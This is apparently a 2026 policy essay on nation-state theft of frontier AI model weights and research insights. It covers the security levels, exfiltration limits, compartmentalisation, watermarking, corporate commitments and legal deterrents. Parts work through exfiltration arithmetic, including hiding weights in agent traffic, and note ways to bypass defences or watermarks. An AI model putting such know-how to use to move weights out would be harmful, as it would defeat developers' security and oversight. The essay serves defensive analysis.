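The shortage would matter much more if AI systems did most AI research, because the number of copies would then partly determine how fast a country's models improved. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, since they repeat one another's work and wait for the same results. If output rises with the square root of their number, which is only an assumption, a country with a tenth of the copies would do about a third of the research. A thief that caught up by stealing the owner's model would make about two months of progress while the owner made six, leaving it four months behind again. It might fall further behind,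 because experiments also need chips.

The owner doesn't spend all its chips on research, however. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that AI companies slow down by moving compute to other uses, and gave two invented examples. The company that had not slowed down spent 66 per cent of its compute on making its models more capable. The one that had slowed down spent 20 per cent on this and 51 per cent on serving customers. A thief with no customers and a tenth of the owner's chips could use them all for research, which would give it about 15 per cent as much research compute as the first company but half as much as the second. A stolen model would therefore help a rival more if the owner had agreed to slow down and the rival had not.

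### How long the lead would last

A stolen model is worth having only until the thief's own companies can match it. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones gives a rough idea of how long that would take China, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a closed model on public sale first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

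Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and in October it put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. ChinaTalk puts the average Chinese lag at about seven months. Its author adds a personal estimate of two more, because American companies hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

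The gap in hacking ability probably matters most to an intelligence service. It is also longer than the gap in general ability, so a service might want to steal a model even if its country's companies had nearly caught up on ordinary tests.

Stealing a model that is already on public sale is often not worth the trouble. If the thief state's own companies will match the model within three months of its release, and the state needs three and a half months to get a stolen copy working, the copy will be out of date before it runs. The state could also buy access to the model in the meantime. Stealing the same model two months before its release would give the state a six-week advantage. If its companies are seven months behind public models, it would gain three and a half months by stealing at release and five and a half by stealing two months earlier.

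Each month of advantage is also worth more when progress is faster. METR estimated in November that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a model that is six months ahead represents what used to be a year of progress, a thief has more to gain from it but less time to use it before the owner's next model arrives.

The size of the lead also affects how long the owner can wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Qian, a research scholar at the British research organisation GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that any lead would satisfy Washington. On a recent trip there, Qian asked people how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. But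 if Amodei is right, a theft would do harm even if the thief never overtook the owner, because it would take away time that the owner had meant to spend on safety.

### Weights against insights

A state needs the weights to deploy a stolen model before its owner, but it might prefer the algorithmic insights behind them if its goal is to stay close to the frontier for years.

RAND estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, a rival seven months behind that stole every insight the leader had gained in that time would get roughly as much out of its chips as if it had 1.9 times as many. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, the figure would be about 3.6. Either would be a very large gain for any company, but neither comes close to making up for a 16-fold shortage of compute. That would take two and a half years of algorithmic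 progress at RAND's rate, and the rival could steal only seven months' worth.

That estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023, but more recent evidence also suggests that algorithms are valuable. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were more capable than any earlier model, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ training operations a second in practice, so 30,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ in a little over three months. Many states could assemble that many chips, but they would also need to know how to train such models with them.

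backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew a worrying conclusion from Anthropic's figure. Some proposals for international control of AI assume that only very large, easily monitored computing centres could make dangerous use of new techniques. This anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong thinks that smaller, unmonitored ones may already be enough. A reply pointed out that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more.

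Sam McCandlish of Anthropic made the same point as Kaplan about algorithms but still called compute an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A rival that stole insights would not need to repeat many of the experiments that led to them, but would still need to run some of its own to fit the insights to its models.

The two kinds of theft also overlap, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. For a state with strong AI companies, a steady leak of insights would probably be worth more over a couple of years than one stolen model. The weights would be worth more if the model could do something no other model could and a few thousand copies were enough to make use of it, as might be true of hacking. They would also be worth more to a state that cannot train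 a frontier model at all.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is the best-known forecast of a theft like this. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 scenario correctly anticipated sweeping American export controls on AI chips. *AI 2027* follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

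In the scenario *AI 2027*, China gathers its new chips in one development zone in 2026. The zone holds about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as a single leading American company. Early in 2027, models built by the fictional American company OpenBrain begin to speed up its research dramatically. China is falling further behind, so it steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's most advanced model. The theft cuts China's lag from about six months to two or three, but China remains behind for the rest of the year.

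Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains its security assumptions using an adapted version of RAND's five security levels. To reach a given level, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking the weights within two months. The time limit makes sense because a thief who needed much longer would get an old model. Dean expected leading American companies to be at level 2 until 2026 and then to reach level 3, which would not stop a leading state.

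Dean thought insights would be much harder to protect than weights. He estimated that a thief would need to take only about a kilobyte of the most important secrets a month, compared with two terabytes for the weights. He called this a millionfold difference, although it is about two billionfold by his own figures. He also assumed that about 2,000 people at the leading American company would have access to a substantial share of those secrets in 2026, and that up to 1 per cent of them, or about 20 people, would be passing secrets to China. He based the rate partly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

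Some of these forecasts have held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or slightly below level 3, roughly as Dean expected. Most estimates of China's lag are still close to six months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the doubling in speed METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

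China's AI companies do not appear to have merged into a national project, though Dean expected them to start merging around mid-2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, which a secretive national project would probably not have allowed. Nobody can check the theft yet, because the scenario sets it in early 2027 and no such theft has become public.

The assumption that 1 per cent of staff are spies looks weak. Los Alamos had several known spies, but many who helped the Soviet Union did so out of communist conviction, and China has no comparable following among Western AI researchers. Coercion and money might partly make up for the lack of ideological recruits, but there is no public evidence of anything like 20 agents in one company. Dean also relied partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where participants largely agreed about whether a state would steal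 a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

In the forecast, the US government learns of the theft within a month. That seems optimistic, since real intruders have gone unnoticed for years. If the government took longer, OpenBrain would be slower to strengthen its defences, and China could also take the next model. Dean expects the theft to intensify the race and make each side worry more about sabotage by the other, so a late discovery could change the rest of the scenario considerably.

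Another objection is that China might have little need to steal. ChinaTalk estimates that without American advances to learn from, Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. They already gain about as much from following the leaders as they would from a successful theft. The Chinese government might therefore decide that theft isn't worth the risk of exposure, especially since its companies can expect to match a stolen model within months. But their ability to follow depends on access to the leaders' newest models. If American developers keep those models to themselves for longer and get better at blocking distillation, as they are trying to do, theft will become more attractive to China.

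## How well can a developer keep a state out?

A developer can make its models slow and expensive to steal, but none has publicly shown that it could stop a leading state determined to steal them. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly no higher than the third of RAND's five security levels, and only the fourth and fifth should stop a state's own operations. Reaching those levels would change researchers' daily work, and experts disagree about whether the added security justifies the change.

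### Five levels of security for weights

RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop and listed the measures its experts thought were the minimum needed to stop them. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern cloud services, multi-step logins, regular updates | None specified |
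| SL2 | Most opportunistic work by professionals | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access, copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, isolated storage | Four |
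| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed about them, but some companies were slow to reach them. Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry group working on the highest level, said in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

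SL3 is the first level that takes insiders into account. The developer cuts the number of people who can read the weights and gives everyone else a software interface that lets them run or adjust the model but offers no simple way to copy the weights. This partly resolves the debate over how many people should have access, since hundreds can work with a model that only a few could steal.

The developer also has to watch for unusual behaviour, which is harder in an AI data centre than in an office. *Data Center Security Standards for AI: A Gap Analysis*, published by the Washington think tank FAI, warned that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data. A company may hesitate to shut down machines it suspects have been compromised, because idle chips are expensive.

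At SL4 the developer does not rely on software for the most important protections. A program that blocks copying may contain a flaw known only to the attacker, so hardware has to enforce the block. RAND also recommends vetting investors and giving the security team the power to refuse compromises on security.

The extra layers are there because a leading state already knows of many such flaws. If it had a 50 per cent chance of breaking each layer, it would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four layers 6 per cent and eight layers 0.4 per cent. If it had an 80 per cent chance at each, the figures would be 64, 41 and 17 per cent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off several of them, a thief who takes over that administrator's account can do the same.

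### Confidential computing and limits on outgoing data

A thief can bypass ordinary encryption by waiting until the model runs, because the chips need readable weights. Confidential computing greatly reduces this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted in storage and in transit between machines, and decrypting them only inside a protected area of the hardware. The hardware receives the key only after a check confirms that it is genuine and running approved code. A thief who had taken over the rest of the server would see only encrypted data.

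RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the best next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for production. It still needed work in 2026, when more than 20 leaders and experts ranked it fourth among the field's most important tasks and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*). Gekker and two co-authors work for a company that sells AI security services and disclosed that they could profit from some of the recommendations, though the ranking came from the wider group.

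The remaining gaps are mostly in the chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory isolated. Chipmakers also don't promise that their products will resist physical attacks, and no current chip stops someone from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to press chipmakers for them well in advance.

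A limit on outgoing data is cruder and may be more dependable. The developer physically caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so a thief who has beaten every other defence still needs months to get a copy out. This suits weights better than any other secret because they are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, called them "uniquely defensible" for that reason.

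RAND's experts argued heatedly in 2024 about limits on how much text a model can send out. Some thought a developer could impose them with little harm to legitimate use, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. Their effect probably depends on who is using the model. If 5,000 employees each received 100,000 words a day, far more than most people could read, the total would be about 3 gigabytes. A thief who used the entire allowance would need almost two years to remove a two-terabyte model. A public chatbot with 100 million users might send out 3 terabytes of text a day, so a limit high enough for its customers would let a thief remove the same model in less than a day.

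AI agents weaken the limit even for internal use. If a company ran 200,000 copies of a model at 50 tokens a second each, they would produce about 40 megabytes a second, enough to carry the whole model in 14 hours. A thief who hid the weights in 1 per cent of that traffic would need about two months. The protection would weaken just as AI took over more of the research and the model became more valuable. The usual remedy is to keep the agents' work inside a second closed network, so that a thief has to get the data out of that network as well.

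### Is the highest level still out of reach?

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and called for more research so that developers could serve customers at that level. Several groups have since worked on designs for it.

The most detailed public design comes from the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that Thiergart helps lead. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency contributed to its March 2026 draft, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

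Under this design, research takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights sit in smaller enclaves that run only approved code and have physical limits on how much data can leave. Larger transfers between enclaves go on encrypted storage devices. Each enclave must be in a single building, but training one model across several data centres requires constant fast connections between them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become infeasible and ask for ideas. They are also unsure whether a private company's background checks could ever be good enough without government help.

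Protecting a finished model looks easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that a developer could build SL5 facilities for running trained models today with proven technology. The facilities would use devices that physically let data flow in only one direction, software that rarely changes, and very few connections. These limits make them unsuitable for most customers, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. It also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim that such facilities would stop a top-priority operation is still untested.

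Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed during 2026. In May it doubted that they would be feasible in the next one to two years. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of past plans, the company was then exploring a very small simulation of research under extreme security to learn how much this would reduce productivity. By October it had built the prototype and said it would soon run some models in isolated environments. It had spent little effort on the physical security such a setup would need. It has not published how much the isolation slowed its researchers, a figure that would help settle much of the argument about lost productivity.

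Common standards are also starting to appear. The US standards agency NIST released a draft analysis of AI data centre security this summer, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The programme NIST (2026) published for a July workshop included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and the Task Force's overlay for SL5. Such standards would let an outsider check a company against a written list, which is hard to do with RAND's benchmarks because RAND did not intend them as a complete standard.

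In its safety roadmap, updated in October, Anthropic (2026) says it is plausible that AI could fully automate, or at least dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens and the Task Force keeps to its schedule, developers would run their most valuable models for a year or more before the strongest defences were ready.

### Keeping insights in

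The defences described so far protect a file. Insights are in messages, documents and people's heads, so in 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up five more security levels to protect them. The main defence in these levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that no one person or system holds them all.

At the second security level, limiting sensitive work to the teams that need it is only a habit. At the third, the company sets up formal compartments with code names, and its login system restricts each one to its members. Staff work only on company devices and cannot use portable storage, and software monitors them for unusual behaviour. Controls like these might have caught Linwei Ding, who spent about a year moving Google's documents to a personal account.

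From the fourth level on, the company encrypts each compartment separately, so that a planted employee can read only one. It shields rooms against eavesdropping and bans outside devices. The rules also cover employees' private lives, requiring them to report certain relationships and follow strict travel rules. Employees have to submit their publications for review. They must also take holidays, because a colleague covering for someone may notice what that person has been hiding.

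At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on protected insights happens at secure sites. Staff need government clearance or something like it. The company restricts their travel and might house them on site. It also buys equipment for different compartments through separate channels, so one compromised supplier cannot expose everything.

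The ban on belonging to two compartments may be the hardest of these rules for an AI company to follow. Researchers often need to combine ideas about data, architecture and training, and somebody has to decide how the parts fit together. Klaus Fuchs could give away so much because his job required him to understand the whole design of the bomb. If an AI company has even a few people in such positions, compartments would limit what most of its staff could steal but would not stop the people most useful to a rival state.

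AI tools create a newer weakness. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal a restricted technique to an employee who asks an innocent question. The company could give each compartment its own assistant, but each assistant would then have access to less code and be less useful.

A developer doesn't need the same level of security for everything. RAND gives the example of a developer that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. This is much cheaper than protecting both equally. But experts rated careless talk and former employees as threats that even amateurs could exploit, so such a developer would be accepting a large risk that its insights would leak.

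### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has published the most detail about its plans, and it has also loosened its commitments. Its original policy, from September 2023, called for stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, once a model passed a certain level of capability, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause.

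Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its current safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. The plans for ASL-3 that Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website date from October 2024. They include approval by several people before anyone gets access to the weights, access that expires, and research tools that never access the weight files directly.

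Anthropic now includes SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It says security roughly at that level will probably be necessary once AI can replace its research staff, or once AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress. It makes a similar recommendation for models that could replace rare experts in designing new biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances.

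In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. The criticism seems largely right about security against states. Anthropic does promise that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. That is a real commitment, but a company in a close race may never have such evidence.

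The threshold for the SL4 recommendation may be near, because METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The policy also requires that automation plausibly explain most of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic has also left out the attackers whom RAND's experts feared most. In May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard, which had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. It reasoned that the main danger from its models at the time was that many people might use them to make weapons, and that tricking the public product was an easier way to do this than stealing a model. The few employees able to steal a model would, in its view, add little to that risk. This reasoning made sense for a model whose danger came from mass misuse, but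 it makes less sense for one that speeds up AI research, because a rival state could do harm with a single copy.

The company's next large security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. By January it also aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. If that works, it would help most against insiders, since an employee who collected documents from outside their own project would stand out.

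Google DeepMind also used RAND's scale in the 2025 version of its safety framework. It recommended SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it. OpenAI used its own categories that year and promised to stop developing any model that reached the most dangerous category until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

Outside assessments are scarce. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. Nobody had published a firmer estimate. The Financial Times report of December 2026 puts OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly the same levels. Both sources are weak, but together they suggest that security has improved more slowly than the models have.

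### Is slower research worth it?

Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would stop a top-priority operation. A company that held either belief would have a reason to go no higher than SL3, since higher levels would seem unnecessary or futile.

The experts' scores for standard state operations suggest that SL3 is probably too little to stop them. A defence that fails against the most determined attack can still be worth having, because a state can mount only a few top-priority operations at a time, and a company that stops all the others has removed most of the threat. It has also slowed any theft that succeeds, which matters when models go out of date within a year or so.

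*The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, predicted that early transformative AI would need protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, and that its weights would become one of the most sought-after resources in history. A commenter pointed out that these predictions conflict. States would surely make such weights a top priority, so even SL5 might be too low, which is nearly the opposite conclusion from those who would stop at SL3. This argument is hard to answer if AI becomes that important.

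In the dispute over insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that most experts on both sides agreed that strong security was necessary and had high costs. They disagreed mainly about whether a given company's secrets justified the disruption. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence services considered them essential. The intelligence experts have probably seen the kind of eavesdropping these measures are meant to prevent, but they are also used to employers that don't have to compete for staff.

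Thiergart wants SL5, the strictest security level, but thinks some of the usual government methods would fail in AI companies. She says strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much and US security clearances take too long. Many of the best researchers are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She argues for adapting government methods where possible and inventing others. Her objections carry some weight because she is trying to make SL5 work.

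As a rough calculation, suppose strict security slowed a company's research by 10 per cent, or a little over a month each year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. The security would be worth it if it cut the yearly chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. If it slowed research by 25 per cent, it would have to cut that chance by 50 points, which is implausible unless theft is already likely.

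There are two more reasons to favour more security. This counts only the lead, but a thief could also do harm with the model, for instance by using it for hacking. And a rival that learns from the leader's public models would slow down somewhat when the leader did, so the lead would probably shrink by less than a month.

Individual companies still have a reason to underinvest in security. Strict measures slow a company's own research, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A company that tightened security alone could also lose staff to competitors with looser rules.

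Heavy secrecy also makes developers harder to check. The controls that stop employees from passing secrets to a foreign service also stop them from noticing that a colleague's project is dangerous. Anthropic used to share its full, unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July it has promised the full reports only to a group of at least 200 employees, and it shares a lightly redacted version with the rest, because some of the information is so sensitive. Outside reviewers may each see different sections, so it's possible that no outsider will read a whole report. The public sees even less. For example, Anthropic removed the explanation for its faster progress from METR's findings.

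Some secrecy about a company's defences is reasonable, since a full account would help a thief, but it means the public has to take their strength on trust. Outside evaluators who work inside the company, with access to nearly everything and freedom to publish their conclusions, would reduce this problem. Anthropic has said it will embed some, and it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them. But each evaluator would be one more person for an intelligence service to approach, so a company would have to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

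### Tracing a stolen copy

Some defences work only after a theft. One is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. Brown and colleagues tested one that records when and where the developer made the copy. Their method spreads a 128-bit label over many randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model, changing each very slightly. Adding the label took a tenth of a second on one chip. If each data centre's copy had its own label, a company that found a stolen copy could tell which site it came from.

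The watermark survived some further training, which a thief might do to adapt the model. After the researchers trained the marked model on 1.2 million more tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the mark's raw bits had changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole label. They did not test the mark against deliberate removal. A thief skilled enough to steal a frontier model would probably try to remove it, and might succeed.

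The owner also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark. That could happen if the thief published or sold them, as with the leaked Mistral model, but it is very unlikely if a government keeps its copy on an isolated network. The watermark may therefore deter a dishonest customer or employee more than it deters an intelligence service.

Planting false information can help a company detect a theft earlier. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights as decoys. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so an attempt to copy one is a strong sign of an intruder. RAND lists "canary traps" among the fourth-level measures for protecting insights. A company using one gives each group a version of a document with a different harmless false detail. If one of those details turns up in a rival's work, the company knows which group leaked it.

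Canary traps also make real secrets less useful to a thief. A state that knows its target plants false details has to test whatever it steals, as Kurchatov's staff did with the atomic papers, and testing a training technique ties up scarce chips. The false details can also mislead the company's own researchers unless it chooses them carefully.

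## What can governments do to deter or punish the theft?

Only a government can jail a thief, cut a foreign company off from trade or threaten the state behind a theft. But the people who gain most from a theft are usually in the rival state, where the victim's courts can't reach them.

### Prosecuting the thief

The main American law is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Its central offence, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021), covers anyone who steals, copies, buys or receives a trade secret "intending or knowing" that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. An organisation faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs it avoided. If a stolen model were valued at GPT-4's reported training cost of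 $78 million, the fine could reach $234 million.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that a state ordered the theft. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, settled this for its region in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024), when it upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Judge Chhabria read the law the same way in Linwei Ding's case, where the espionage counts failed because of Ding's intent when he copied the files. Chhabria also found no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex.

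A test of intent works poorly against professional espionage. If a foreign service recruited an engineer through an ordinary-looking start-up, he might believe he was helping a private company. He would then be guilty only of ordinary trade secret theft, even though a state had planned the operation. An engineer who acted alone but hoped from the start to sell to a foreign ministry could be guilty of espionage.

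The practical loss to prosecutors is smaller than it looks. Ordinary trade secret theft carries up to 10 years per count, according to Courthouse News Service, but Ding received less than one year for seven counts.

Other countries have looser tests. Since 2021 Chinese law has made it a crime to steal trade secrets for any organisation or person abroad, whether or not a government benefits. Britain's National Security Act of 2023 can reach people who ought reasonably to have known that they were acting for a foreign power. A looser test would make it easier to win cases like Ding's, but also to convict people whose foreign dealings were innocent. The China Initiative showed how much harm even failed cases can do.

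The United States has had little success prosecuting the foreign parties to a theft. In 2012 it charged Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, with obtaining the American company DuPont's secrets for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how Pangang spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served it with a summons, and twice took a claim of immunity to an appeals court. The trial began on 7 July 2026, and the government dropped the case for good six days later without giving a reason. Walter Liew, the California engineer who sold Pangang the technology under contracts worth about $28 million, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014.

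Xu Yanjun, who tried to steal American jet engine technology, was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the Justice Department. Two years after he was sentenced to 20 years in prison, he went home in a prisoner exchange that freed three Americans (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*). His case may discourage officers from travelling, but a service that expects to get its people back has less to fear from long sentences. Criminal law deters employees much more strongly than intelligence officers, because employees have a career and a home in the country they steal from.

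### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first American export control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider rule on AI chips. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, and officials would normally have refused one except for close allies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The government believed no existing model was covered.

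Companies never had to comply with the rule. Its main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The repeal also removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

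An export control would not have stopped spies, because they would not have applied for a licence. It could have made prosecution easier, because wilfully breaking American export law carries up to 20 years in prison and prosecutors do not have to prove a benefit to a foreign government. But its threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them for hacking. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls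 To Advanced AI Models*. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, published later that month.

The order did nothing to secure the weights, but it showed that the government can act within a day and that restricting foreigners' access is very disruptive for a company with customers and staff around the world.

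The November rule that ended the weights control may do more to limit a thief, because it restricts rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A thief could stay below it and still run several copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, but would find it harder to rent enough chips abroad to give thousands of officials access.

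### Sanctions and the model theft bill

Sanctions can reach people whom prosecutors can't arrest, and the government can impose them without convincing a jury. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, the State Department can penalise foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department first used the law in February 2026, against the Russian citizen Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies.

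The October sanctions on Ding's company and MiraclePlus came under the same law. They may include freezing the companies' American assets, according to The Straits Times. Ding's company had barely any staff, so the sanctions fell mainly on MiraclePlus, which backs many other start-ups. MiraclePlus said it was trying to get them lifted. China promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response, the Associated Press reported. The sanctions' most useful effect may be to give foreign investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

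The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, deals with distillation rather than stolen weights, despite its title. It would direct the government to identify, punish and deter the practice, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April 2026, according to CNAS. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

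After the September advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" (CNN). Companies on the Entity List need a licence to receive American goods or technology. As of early December, the United States does not appear to have penalised any of the six for distillation. It did put Z.AI on the list in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, but for helping the Chinese military.

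Just Security favours raising the pressure in steps, from the Entity List to a ban on renting American computing power and finally to blocking sanctions, with clear conditions for lifting each one. But Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The United States had a rule to close that gap but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of heavy rare earths, metals that the United States has little capacity to refine. Bessent's threat may be useful without being carried out if it makes the companies more cautious, but it will lose force if nothing follows.

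### Duties on developers

Governments can also make developers protect their models. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now do this to some extent.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Generally above 10²⁵ |
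| Security duty | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | Much the same | Adequate protection for the model and the equipment it runs on |
| Reporting a theft | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, on largely the same terms | Within five days for a serious breach, including theft of weights |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

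California and New York require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan, but neither sets a minimum level of security. A company could publish a modest plan, follow it and comply with the law, yet still be vulnerable to theft by a leading foreign state.

The condition about injuries matters even more. If a foreign service quietly copied a frontier model, nobody would be hurt right away, so California's law would not require the company to report the theft. The New York legislature first passed a broader definition that included theft of weights when it clearly raised the risk of serious harm, but lawmakers later rewrote the act to largely match California's law.

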